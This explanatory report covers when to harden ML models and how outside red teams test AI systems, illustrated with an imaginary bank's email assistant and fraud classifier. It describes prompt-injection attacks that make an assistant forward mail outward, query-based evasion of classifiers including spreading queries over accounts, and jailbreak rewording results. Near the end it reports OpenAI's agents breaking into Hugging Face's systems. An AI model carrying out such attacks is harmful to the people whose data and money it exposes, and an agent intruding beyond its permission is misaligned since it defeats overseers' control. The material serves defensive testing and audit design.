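
Those who considered defences said that their projects were too short to fit in extra security work, that nobody was responsible for protecting the model, and that the data scientists rarely spoke to the security team. Many would have used a ready-made tool from a common software library, but they knew of none.

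Participants disagreed about whether customers would accept lower accuracy. One thought they would if an attack could ruin the whole project. Another said that a bank would not, because less accurate predictions lose it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead. This second view omits the other side of the formula, which is the money a bank loses to successful attacks.

The sample was small, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Many participants worked on models that attackers have little reason to fool, such as sales forecasts. Doing nothing was probably the right decision for them, even if they hadn't made it deliberately.

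More recent surveys suggest the same, but none included a question directly about adversarial training. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), researchers telephoned 350 UK businesses that used AI or planned to. Of those already using it, 47 percent had no security practices specifically for AI and 13 percent were unsure. Businesses without such practices, or with no plans for them, most often said that they hadn't considered them or didn't know enough about them, or that they didn't use AI for anything sensitive (14 percent each).

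Even businesses that had or planned specific practices were often vague about them. Of these businesses, 27 percent mentioned firewalls and 29 percent didn't know what the practices were. In the newer DSIT survey, only 24 percent of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its security risks. The surveys covered different groups of businesses, so the lower figure doesn't mean that security has got worse.

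In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals how security practices might affect a machine learning project. About two-thirds expected the largest effect to be on accuracy, which they also rated the most important technical factor. Money mattered less to them than ethics or convenience. The group is too small to represent the industry, and Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of its members at a conference in 2023.

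*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) discusses another explanation, that useful defences exist but are hard to implement. They may slow a system down, reduce its performance or require changes to hardware and working routines. The paper also notes that companies may use some defences without publishing them, so hardening could be more common than it appears from published research.

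Many businesses also have no model of their own to harden. In the 2024 survey, businesses most often got AI by buying ready-made software. DSIT found only 21 percent of those using machine learning had developed it themselves. For the rest, the supplier has to decide whether to harden the model. Suppliers can spread the cost over all their customers, so hardening may be worth it for them even when it wouldn't be for any single customer.

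### When hardening is justified

A company should first find out whether hardening lowers the success rate of new attacks designed against the hardened model. If it doesn't, no attack rate can justify the cost. If it does, the company can calculate the attack share at which hardening breaks even, leaving out the training premium:

p* = c_n z / (c_a(s₀ − s₁) + c_n z).

When all the extra mistakes are false alarms, p* for the bank's classifier is about 1 payment in 16,000, or 62 attempts a day. At a 90 percent success rate, 56 of those would succeed. The earlier audit of 30,000 approved payments could only show that there were fewer than about 100 successful evasions a day, so it couldn't rule out hardening. The bank would need to check about 53,000 payments and find no evasions to rule it out with 95 percent confidence.

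An antivirus company has a stronger case, because attackers can study its product at home and it can recover the training cost from many customers. A company whose email assistant must be able to send messages also has a stronger case, since one hijacking could cost more than years of slightly less reliable work. Raff and colleagues also make an exception for governments, which face hostile states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once.

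Hardening is difficult to justify when only employees use the model and no outsider can profit from fooling it, or when a cheap rule outside the model already stops most attacks. Both situations can change as attackers run out of easier targets, so Raff and colleagues recommend that companies keep robustness in their long-term plans.

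## How does an outside black-box test work, and what does a successful attack prove?

A company needs to know how often attacks on its own model succeed to judge whether hardening is worth the cost, and it can hire outsiders to test this. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides such a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual is about generative AI, but most of the phases also suit a classifier.

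Suppose the imaginary bank hires a testing firm to attack its email assistant and its fraud classifier, with black-box access to both.

### What the contract settles

Planning starts with the harm the bank most wants to avoid. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide from the testing firm Schellman, advises buyers to ask what the worst outcome would be and to have the testers try to cause it. That outcome might be a stranger getting customers' records from the assistant, or a gang getting hundreds of stolen-card payments past the classifier.

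The bank and the testers then agree on what the testers may attack and how. Harguess and Ward note that penetration tests usually leave out wider tactics such as deceiving staff, and that testers use a copy to avoid corrupting the live model or exposing customers' data. The bank therefore sets up a copy of the assistant for two invented employees with invented emails, and gives the testers an outside email address for writing to these employees. For the classifier, it provides a page that accepts made-up payments and returns only "approved" or "declined". The contract allows 2,000 emails and 5,000 payments. The testers count every attempt, because a success after 20 emails is more worrying than one after 2,000.

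They also have to define success in advance. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, warn that without written scoring rules, two reviewers can disagree about whether a conversation is a problem. At their company, Scale AI, graders rate the user's request before reading the model's response, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. The two ratings together decide how serious a finding is. For example, if a model writes a working scanner for security flaws, graders rate this as critical if the request mentioned a specific victim, but only as medium if the user wanted to examine their own code.

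The bank might count an attack on the assistant as successful only if a message from an employee's mailbox arrives at the testers' outside address. If the assistant writes the message but doesn't send it, the testers record this separately.

The length of an engagement depends on its scope. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most of the evaluations it covers. In the "threat-led" tests set out in EU law, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular financial firm. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, according to Springlex's *Article 11 Testing phase* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Before testing begins, the firm has up to three months to submit an initial plan and up to six to submit a detailed scope, according to the law firm Katten.

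Few prices for these tests are public. A compliance note, BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, estimates that a threat-led test costs €150,000 to €500,000 and takes 9 to 14 months in total. This is weak evidence, because BAUER GROUP doesn't have to commission such tests itself. Threat-led tests cover a firm's critical operations, so testing one assistant probably costs much less.

### Looking for a way in

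During reconnaissance, the testers learn what they can about the target from outside. For example, they may be able to tell which family of models a system uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests, according to an account of the July draft by NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual. In the mapping phase, the testers list every point where outsiders can reach or influence the system, along with the safeguards there. Strangers' text could reach the bank's assistant through an email's body, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a web page.

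The attacks begin in the exploitation phase. Testers can work by hand, with automated tools or with AI agents, the three options listed in the guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI). If an attack works, they check whether its effects persist. For example, an assistant that saves a hidden instruction to its memory might obey it again the next day. The testers also try to make the assistant take actions it shouldn't be able to take. In the impact assessment, they then establish how much a successful attack exposes, which could be one message or the whole mailbox.

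### Attacking with outputs alone

Outside testers can't compute gradients on the bank's model, so they need another way to find out which changes will help.

A tester can train a substitute model and attack that. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) describes trying this against three classifiers that detect disguised scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language. The tester had each classifier label 3,000 scripts, trained six types of substitute on those labels, and altered scripts to fool the most promising substitutes. The substitutes rated the altered scripts as very unlikely to be disguised, but the real classifiers still flagged them, even though the tester knew which features the classifiers used, which a complete outsider would not. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) also notes that attacks built on a substitute usually need larger changes and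 succeed less often.

The PowerShell attack also had a problem that doesn't arise with images. It produced a list of altered numbers, which the tester couldn't turn back into a script that still worked. The solution was to search through possible edits to the script itself. Testers of the fraud classifier would similarly search through payments that a criminal could actually make.

If the system returns scores, testers can search the real model directly. The usual aim, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes it, is to reduce the margin

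L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x),

where f_y(x) is the score of the label y that the model gave the original input, and the second term is the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero within the permitted number of queries. Suppose a payment scores 0.80 for fraud and 0.20 for genuine, a margin of 0.60. If a different shop changes the scores to 0.72 and 0.28, the margin falls to 0.44 and the tester keeps that change. The strongest attacks of this kind need only dozens of queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), compared with thousands for attacks that see only decisions.

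A tester who sees only the model's decisions can start from a payment that passes and change it step by step towards the one a criminal would want, reversing any step that gets it declined. This is quick if only one feature matters. For example, if larger payments are always more suspicious, the tester can find the largest approved amount below $1,024, to the nearest dollar, in ten queries, because each answer halves the remaining range. Searching many features at once takes far more queries. The first such attack on images needed millions to match white-box methods, according to *BO-DBA* (2021). Examples in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) took 300 to 1,200. Subtler changes generally needed more queries, which favours card fraudsters because their changes don't have to be subtle.

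Testers can attack a language model by having a second language model write an attempt, read the target's response and revise the attempt. The searches against PIPETTE's agents used up to about 250 tries per task, while the UK AI Security Institute's attack on guard classifiers used hundreds of thousands. Hiding numerical scores does little against this method when the attacker can read the responses, which often show how close an attempt came.

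The table uses round numbers based on these results to show how a limit of 100 queries a day would slow each method.

| Method | Queries assumed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained on the real model's answers | 3,000, then one per attempt | 30 days |
| Search using scores | 50 | Half a day |
| Search using decisions alone | 5,000 | 50 days |
| Language model rewriting attempts | 250 | 2.5 days |

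The limit barely affects an attacker who can see scores, but it is a serious obstacle when the company hides them. Price is a much weaker deterrent. *From Head to Tail* (2025) puts the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more, so 5,000 queries can cost as little as $5.

Attackers can get around both measures by spreading queries over more accounts and, sometimes, by recovering hidden scores. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites an attack on language-model services that let customers make a chosen word more likely. The attacker finds the smallest boost that makes the model choose the word, which reveals how far the word's original score was below the top score.

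Providers can also watch for attacks in progress. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that a search typically sends thousands of nearly identical inputs, so it leaves a recognisable pattern. Queries for training a substitute are harder to spot, and *Caliber* (2026) assumes that a provider can't reliably tell them from legitimate heavy use. Where a service has to return scores, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes altering the scores to mislead the search without changing correct predictions.

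The bank may lift its query limits on the test copy to save time. If so, the report should state this and give the number of queries used, so that the bank can work out how long a real attacker would need. The EU's rules for financial firms also allow the firm to give testers information or access if they get stuck, because testers have less time than criminals and must obey the law. A finding that relied on such help shows what an attacker could do from that point on, but not that an outsider could get that far.

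### Three successes in fifty

Suppose the testers' 140th email gets the assistant to forward a message to their outside address. This proves that someone who can send email to this version of the assistant, with its current instructions, tools and settings, can make it leak a message. A different version may not have this flaw. The EU code treats a model with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as a different version, so the test report should record all of these.

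The assistant's responses vary by chance, so the testers send the same email to 50 fresh copies of the assistant. Three copies forward the message, a success rate of 6 percent. The testers don't count the original success because they chose this email for having worked once, so counting it would inflate the rate.

Fifty repeats give only a rough estimate of the attack's success rate. With three successes, and if the repeats are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.25 to 16.5 percent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would be equally rare.

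A real attacker can also send the email repeatedly, so the report should give the chance of at least one success in a given number of tries. The OWASP manual includes this kind of measure under the name pass@k, according to NeuralTrust. If an attack succeeds in 3 of 50 tests, a rate of 6 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten emails is 46 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 84 percent. With 200 emails, the chance is 92 percent even if the true success rate is at the lower limit of the estimate.

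These figures assume that real employees' assistants behave like the test copies. To check this, the testers should vary the employee's request and the other emails in the mailbox. The EU code lists repeated runs under different conditions among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

Submitting the same payment to the fraud classifier again would reveal nothing new, because an unchanged payment with the same history always gets the same score. The testers therefore make the same alteration to 50 other fraudulent payments. If three pass, the alteration works on about 6 percent of such payments. A fraudster who used it would have most payments declined and could lose a card with each decline.

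### From a flaw to a risk

The success rate on a test copy may not apply to the real bank, which has other protections. Nasr and colleagues misled Gmail's file-type detector on most of the files they altered, but Gmail's other rules still sent some files to the right scanner.

Suppose the bank's live system asks employees to confirm any message to a new address, and they refuse nine out of ten of the attack's requests. The success rate falls from 6 to 0.6 percent. An attacker who sends 200 emails still succeeds about 70 percent of the time if employees judge each request separately. But those emails would produce about 12 requests for confirmation, and someone would probably become suspicious. Testers can find out whether anyone does only by running the attack on a complete copy of the system, with people answering the requests. Schellman's guide similarly recommends that buyers have testers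 demonstrate the full impact of a flaw instead of stopping once they find it.

The flaw also has to be useful to an attacker. A criminal may have no use for a random message from an employee's mailbox, but a password-reset message could give them control of another account. The bank should also consider whether an ordinary phishing email would achieve the same result with less work. In threat-led tests of financial firms, testers address this question before the attack starts, because they base their attack scenarios on a report about the threats to each firm.

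### The report and the retest

For each finding, a useful report gives the success rate, the number of tries, the access the testers had, the likely damage and a remedy. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in future. Developers also add the attack to the automatic tests they run on new versions, which helps them notice if a later change brings the flaw back.

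Another OWASP guide, *AI security testing*, ends its procedure with a retest after the fixes. If a flaw appears only occasionally, the retest needs many runs. If the email works in 3 of 50 attempts before the fix and in none of 50 afterwards, the improvement could be luck, because three successes scattered at random over the 100 attempts would all fall in the first 50 about 12 percent of the time. The testers should also try reworded versions of the email, because a fix may block one wording without blocking the underlying strategy.

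### Who has to run such tests?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention outside testers, so a provider could apparently have its own staff do the testing.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

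Even then, the rules will probably not cover the bank's fraud classifier. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud (Springlex, 2024). The bank's credit-scoring model would have to comply.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to conduct and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The European Commission says this affects only a small number of providers.

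Those providers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The evaluators may get much more than black-box access. The code mainly covers dangers such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control, so a model can go through this process without anyone testing whether a bank's email assistant built on it leaks mail.

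The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The OWASP manual links its procedure to that framework, which should help organisations that already follow it record their test results.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to test their critical systems every year, and firms that regulators classify as critical can expect a threat-led test every three years, according to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Testers run threat-led tests on live systems without telling most staff, so the results reflect the bank's normal defences. But the law covers computer systems in general, and a test may not include any AI model. A bank that wants testers to attack its fraud classifier should make sure the scope document includes the classifier.

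## What does a clean test report leave unknown?

Suppose the testers had sent all 2,000 emails without getting the bank's assistant to leak a single message. This clean result would put an upper limit on how often attacks like theirs succeed, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant is safe. The limit may be higher than the bank expects.

### What 2,000 failures rule out

If n independent tries all fail, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, as in the audit of approved payments. After 2,000 failures, the limit is 0.15 percent per try. The true rate could be zero, but if it were 0.15 percent, about one in 20 tests of 2,000 tries would still find nothing.

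Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the bank has to consider what a persistent attacker could do at that rate. With 1,000 emails, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent.

To be 95 percent confident that the chance of at least one of 1,000 emails succeeding is below 5 percent, the bank would need about 58,000 tries, all of them failures. At the same confidence level and risk limit, testers need about 58 times as many tries as the attacker will make, however many that is.

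The bank can also multiply the rate by the number of attacks it expects, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for language models in general. If outsiders send its staff 10,000 hostile emails a year, a rate of 0.15 percent would mean 15 leaks. The result depends on what counts as a failure. In that paper's experiments, broadening the definition to include responses such as gibberish changed how the models compared.

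All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and 2,000 emails from one team probably aren't. Testers reword their best ideas, and He and colleagues found that automated attack generators do the same. Suppose the emails used 20 strategies, each worded 100 ways. If all the wordings of a strategy tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 20 tries than to 2,000, and the upper limit on the share of strategies that work is 14 percent.

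### Attackers choose their attacks

Even a correct limit on the success rate covers only attacks drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Suppose the testers draw from a pool of possible emails in which one in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.01 percent, far below the limit, and a test with 2,000 emails would miss the flaw 82 percent of the time. But an attacker who discovers such an email, or buys it from someone who has, succeeds on the first try. Attackers can also refine an attack that rarely works, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did against Meta-SecAlign.

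Rewording alone can greatly change the chance that a model answers a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most effective rewording.

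Repeating a request unchanged can also produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 requests when it produced only its most likely response. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74.0 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase could be grading error, because another model judged the answers. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even if every response were harmless.

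### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers of popular models worry about failures with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which plain sampling can't measure with a practical number of samples. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would take three billion tries without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests instead. A request that fails once may still have a small chance of succeeding on another run. The researchers estimate this probability, p, for every request in the test and convert it to a score,

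ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, as the statistics of extreme values predicts under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among many more requests.

A straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and −log p shrinks by a third at each step. The most dangerous of 10,000 requests would then succeed with probability 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous of 100,000 with probability about 0.002. An ordinary test of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no successes.

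Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful text. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close and 34 percent were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a normal curve to all the scores was less accurate. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and 72 percent of its forecasts were too low.

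These results cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, with requests from the same source and attackers who don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to more natural data, real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, so it understated the risk.

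One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input that the test lacks but users eventually send. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. The scores of common prompts may be unrelated to those of the rare ones, in which case no forecast based on common prompts can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model. They have retrained only models with up to eight billion parameters, and they warn that the training may lower a model's risk score without making it safer.

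A developer with the model's parameters can also use importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version and sample responses from that. Each harmful response counts as

(its probability under the real model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

A failing response that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write than the real model is therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely fails in one of the ways the real model does, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains.

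Testers with black-box access can't use importance sampling of this kind. They can send each email repeatedly to estimate its success rate and then extrapolate as Jones and colleagues do, but at 100 repeats per email, the bank's 2,000 tries would cover only 20 different emails.

### Estimating what two teams missed

If the bank hires two teams that work independently, it can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it on inspections since the 1990s. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, cites a recent use in security audits that language models performed on web applications.

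Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 6 in common. The first team has found 6 of the second team's 15, or 40 percent. If those 15 are a fair sample, the first team has found about 40 percent of all the flaws, so the total is

N = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, which leaves 21 of the estimated 50 undiscovered. Chapman's correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 47. The standard error is about 10, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 29 known flaws to nearly 70.

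The calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find. *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models, notes that testers tend towards familiar and easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easy finds can strengthen this tendency. Easy flaws increase the overlap and make the search look more complete than it is. Suppose that any competent team would have found 5 of the 6 shared flaws. Without those 5, the teams found 15 and 10 flaws with 1 in common, which implies 150 harder flaws and a total of 155. An estimate from a single shared flaw is very rough, and Chapman's version of the calculation gives a total of 92, but both totals are far above the first estimate of 50.

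The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on attachments and the other on calendar invitations, few flaws will be found by both, however thorough the teams are. False findings also raise the estimate, because two teams seldom make the same mistake. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes both problems in a count of citations within a mathematical proof.

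With more teams, the bank could use statistical models that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, which few companies would pay for. And if both teams report nothing, there is no overlap to measure. The bank could instead plant ten known weaknesses in the test copy, as researchers have put known mistakes back into documents to check how well inspections work. A team that finds only four of the ten has probably missed real flaws too, so its clean report deserves little trust.

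### How much testers' findings differ

The best evidence on differences between testers comes from ordinary computer systems. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. Together they found 49 different flaws, but each found between 3 and 13, about seven on average. Most participants found the same two flaws, and most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

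A bank that hired one of these testers would therefore have learned of about a seventh of the flaws that the ten found between them. The share would probably be higher in a normal engagement, because these testers worked for up to 10 hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The network was also much larger than a single email assistant.

Even ten testers can all miss the same weakness. In one test, none of the ten got into an older server, because modern browsers would not load its login page, but an AI agent got in from the command line.

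In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021), student teams working independently on one application recorded more than 450 flaws, which their teachers reduced to 191 by removing duplicates and false findings. The flaws found also depend on the method. Elder, Zahan and colleagues applied four methods to a medical records system with almost four million lines of code in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022). Automatic scanning of the source code found the most flaws, but people exploring the running system found more of the severe ones. Each method found flaws that the other three missed.

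### Scope, updates and the paying client

A clean report covers only what the contract allowed the testers to attack. If the bank's contract covered only the text of emails, the report gives no information about attachments or calendar invitations. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that tests of AI concentrate too much on the model and neglect how it interacts with users and other systems. A test at the bank could check whether the assistant resists hidden instructions but not whether employees approve its requests without reading them.

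The report also goes out of date. The bank retrains its fraud classifier every 13 weeks, so if the test and report take six weeks, the tested model has at most seven weeks left in service when the report arrives. The assistant can change with less warning if its supplier updates the underlying language model.

The bank chooses the testers, pays them and may ask for changes to the report. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such auditors "external" and reserve "third-party" for those the audited organisation doesn't hire, such as regulators and journalists. An external tester who wants more work from the bank has a reason to accept a narrow scope or soften a finding. Testers may not do this often, but a reader can't rule it out. The EU's Digital Services Act reduces a similar risk for large online platforms by barring an auditor from serving the same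 company for more than ten years in a row.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, where the starting presumption determines who must supply the evidence. If the bank presumes that its assistant is safe until someone breaks it, less testing makes a good result more likely. For example, if attacks succeed 0.15 percent of the time, a test with 100 tries has an 86 percent chance of finding none that work. If the bank instead presumes that the success rate is at least 0.15 percent, the testers need about 2,000 tries without a successful attack to rule that out, so a short test can't produce a pass.

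### Is red teaming for show?

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times as a way to make AI safe. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the term was too vague to support such a policy. They examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found little agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. Testers with limited time often returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untested. Only half the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning protection that reassures people without making them safer.

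Majumdar and colleagues also criticize AI companies for using red teaming mostly to look for flaws in finished models. Red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, starting with whether to build the system at all. The researchers argue that red teaming is only for show if a company has no process for fixing what the testers find and checking the repairs.

Both criticisms are good reasons to distrust a bare statement that outsiders have tested a model. They are weaker objections to testing itself, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. The bank's 2,000 emails would almost certainly have exposed an assistant that leaked one time in a hundred. That is useful to know if the report also makes clear what the emails couldn't have exposed.

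*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports about advanced AI models for how fully they described the evaluation, not for its quality. All 20 included at least some information about what the evaluators tested and how, but 13 included none about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 included none about how the developer chose and paid them.

### What an honest report states

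The table adapts Staufer and colleagues' recommendations and Feffer and colleagues' test-planning questions to the bank's assistant. The details are invented.

| What the report states | Example |
|---|---|
| What the testers attacked | The assistant's exact version, instructions, tools and settings |
| What they left out | Attachments, calendar invitations and deception of staff |
| Who they were | Two testers, with their experience, how the bank chose them and what it paid |
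| What access and help they had | Emails only, with the bank's usual sending limits switched off |
| What they tried | 2,000 emails based on 20 strategies, over three weeks |
| What counted as success | A message from the mailbox reaching the testers' outside address |
| What the result rules out | A success rate above 0.15 percent per email, if the tries were independent and attackers write similar emails |
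| When the result expires | At any change to the model, its tools or its instructions |
| Who reviewed the report | The bank's security manager, with a list of the changes requested |

The testers should also explain their main choices, such as why they used those 20 strategies and why they think a real attacker would have similar resources. The bank may need to keep some details secret, including the wording of attacks that nearly worked, but it can black those out in the published version and still disclose the number of tries, the scope and who paid.

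## What do deeper access, public contests and automated attackers add to a test?

The bank can learn more than it would from one team's 2,000 emails by letting testers see inside the system, inviting hundreds of people to attack a copy of it, or running software that writes attacks automatically. These options reveal different flaws, and deeper access helps much more with some questions than with others.

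### What testers can do with deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that a serious audit needs access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They can't separately test parts of the system, such as a filter that screens the model's responses. When they find a failure, they can seldom tell what caused it.

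With white-box access, testers can search for harmful inputs using the model's gradients, which black-box testers can only approximate. White-box testers can also alter the model's internal activations, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input alone. Real outsiders may be unable to carry out an attack that succeeds with this access. But a failed white-box attack is more reassuring than a failed black-box one because the testers had more access.

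Access to documents, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, source code, details of how the company uses the model and its internal test results. The bank's testers might learn from an old test report that nobody had tried calendar invitations, and start there. Training data can also contain signs of poisoning that a test of outputs would miss.

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can train it a little further. Developers often train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing it, and training on a few new examples can make the model reveal it.

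The bank built its own fraud classifier, so it can give testers all three kinds of access. A supplier owns the language model behind the bank's email assistant, so for the assistant the bank can share only what it controls, such as the instructions, tool permissions and records of past actions.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare what auditors can prove with each kind of access and conclude that every auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the finished model. Two models trained on the same data can behave very differently, because the result also depends on the training method and on chance. An auditor who reads only the data or the training code therefore can't say how the finished model behaves, whereas querying the model provides evidence of its behavior.

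They also see practical advantages in black-box access, which exposes few trade secrets and little private data. Auditors can use it before release and to test situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on later versions of a model, which would suit the bank's regularly retrained fraud classifier. Broader access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, so a leak would do more damage and could help attackers.

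Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests miss some things, including what the developers intended and whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, for example, one part of Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which spread emotional posts more widely. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the ranking formula might have questioned the weighting sooner.

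The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want deeper access for any audit that has to be rigorous, while Cen and Alur want auditors to work out first what evidence they need beyond queries. Whether to give deeper access then depends partly on how well a company can prevent leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets testers run their tools on the model but not copy its parameters, or a secure room at the developer's offices, backed by confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign.

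Such safeguards take staff time and don't remove every risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. A tester who works for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and match them to the vague standards in the EU's code of practice. Time can be the tightest limit. For example, two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

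Readers can tell little from a label such as "on-site access" about how much investigators could examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

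### How much more do testers find?

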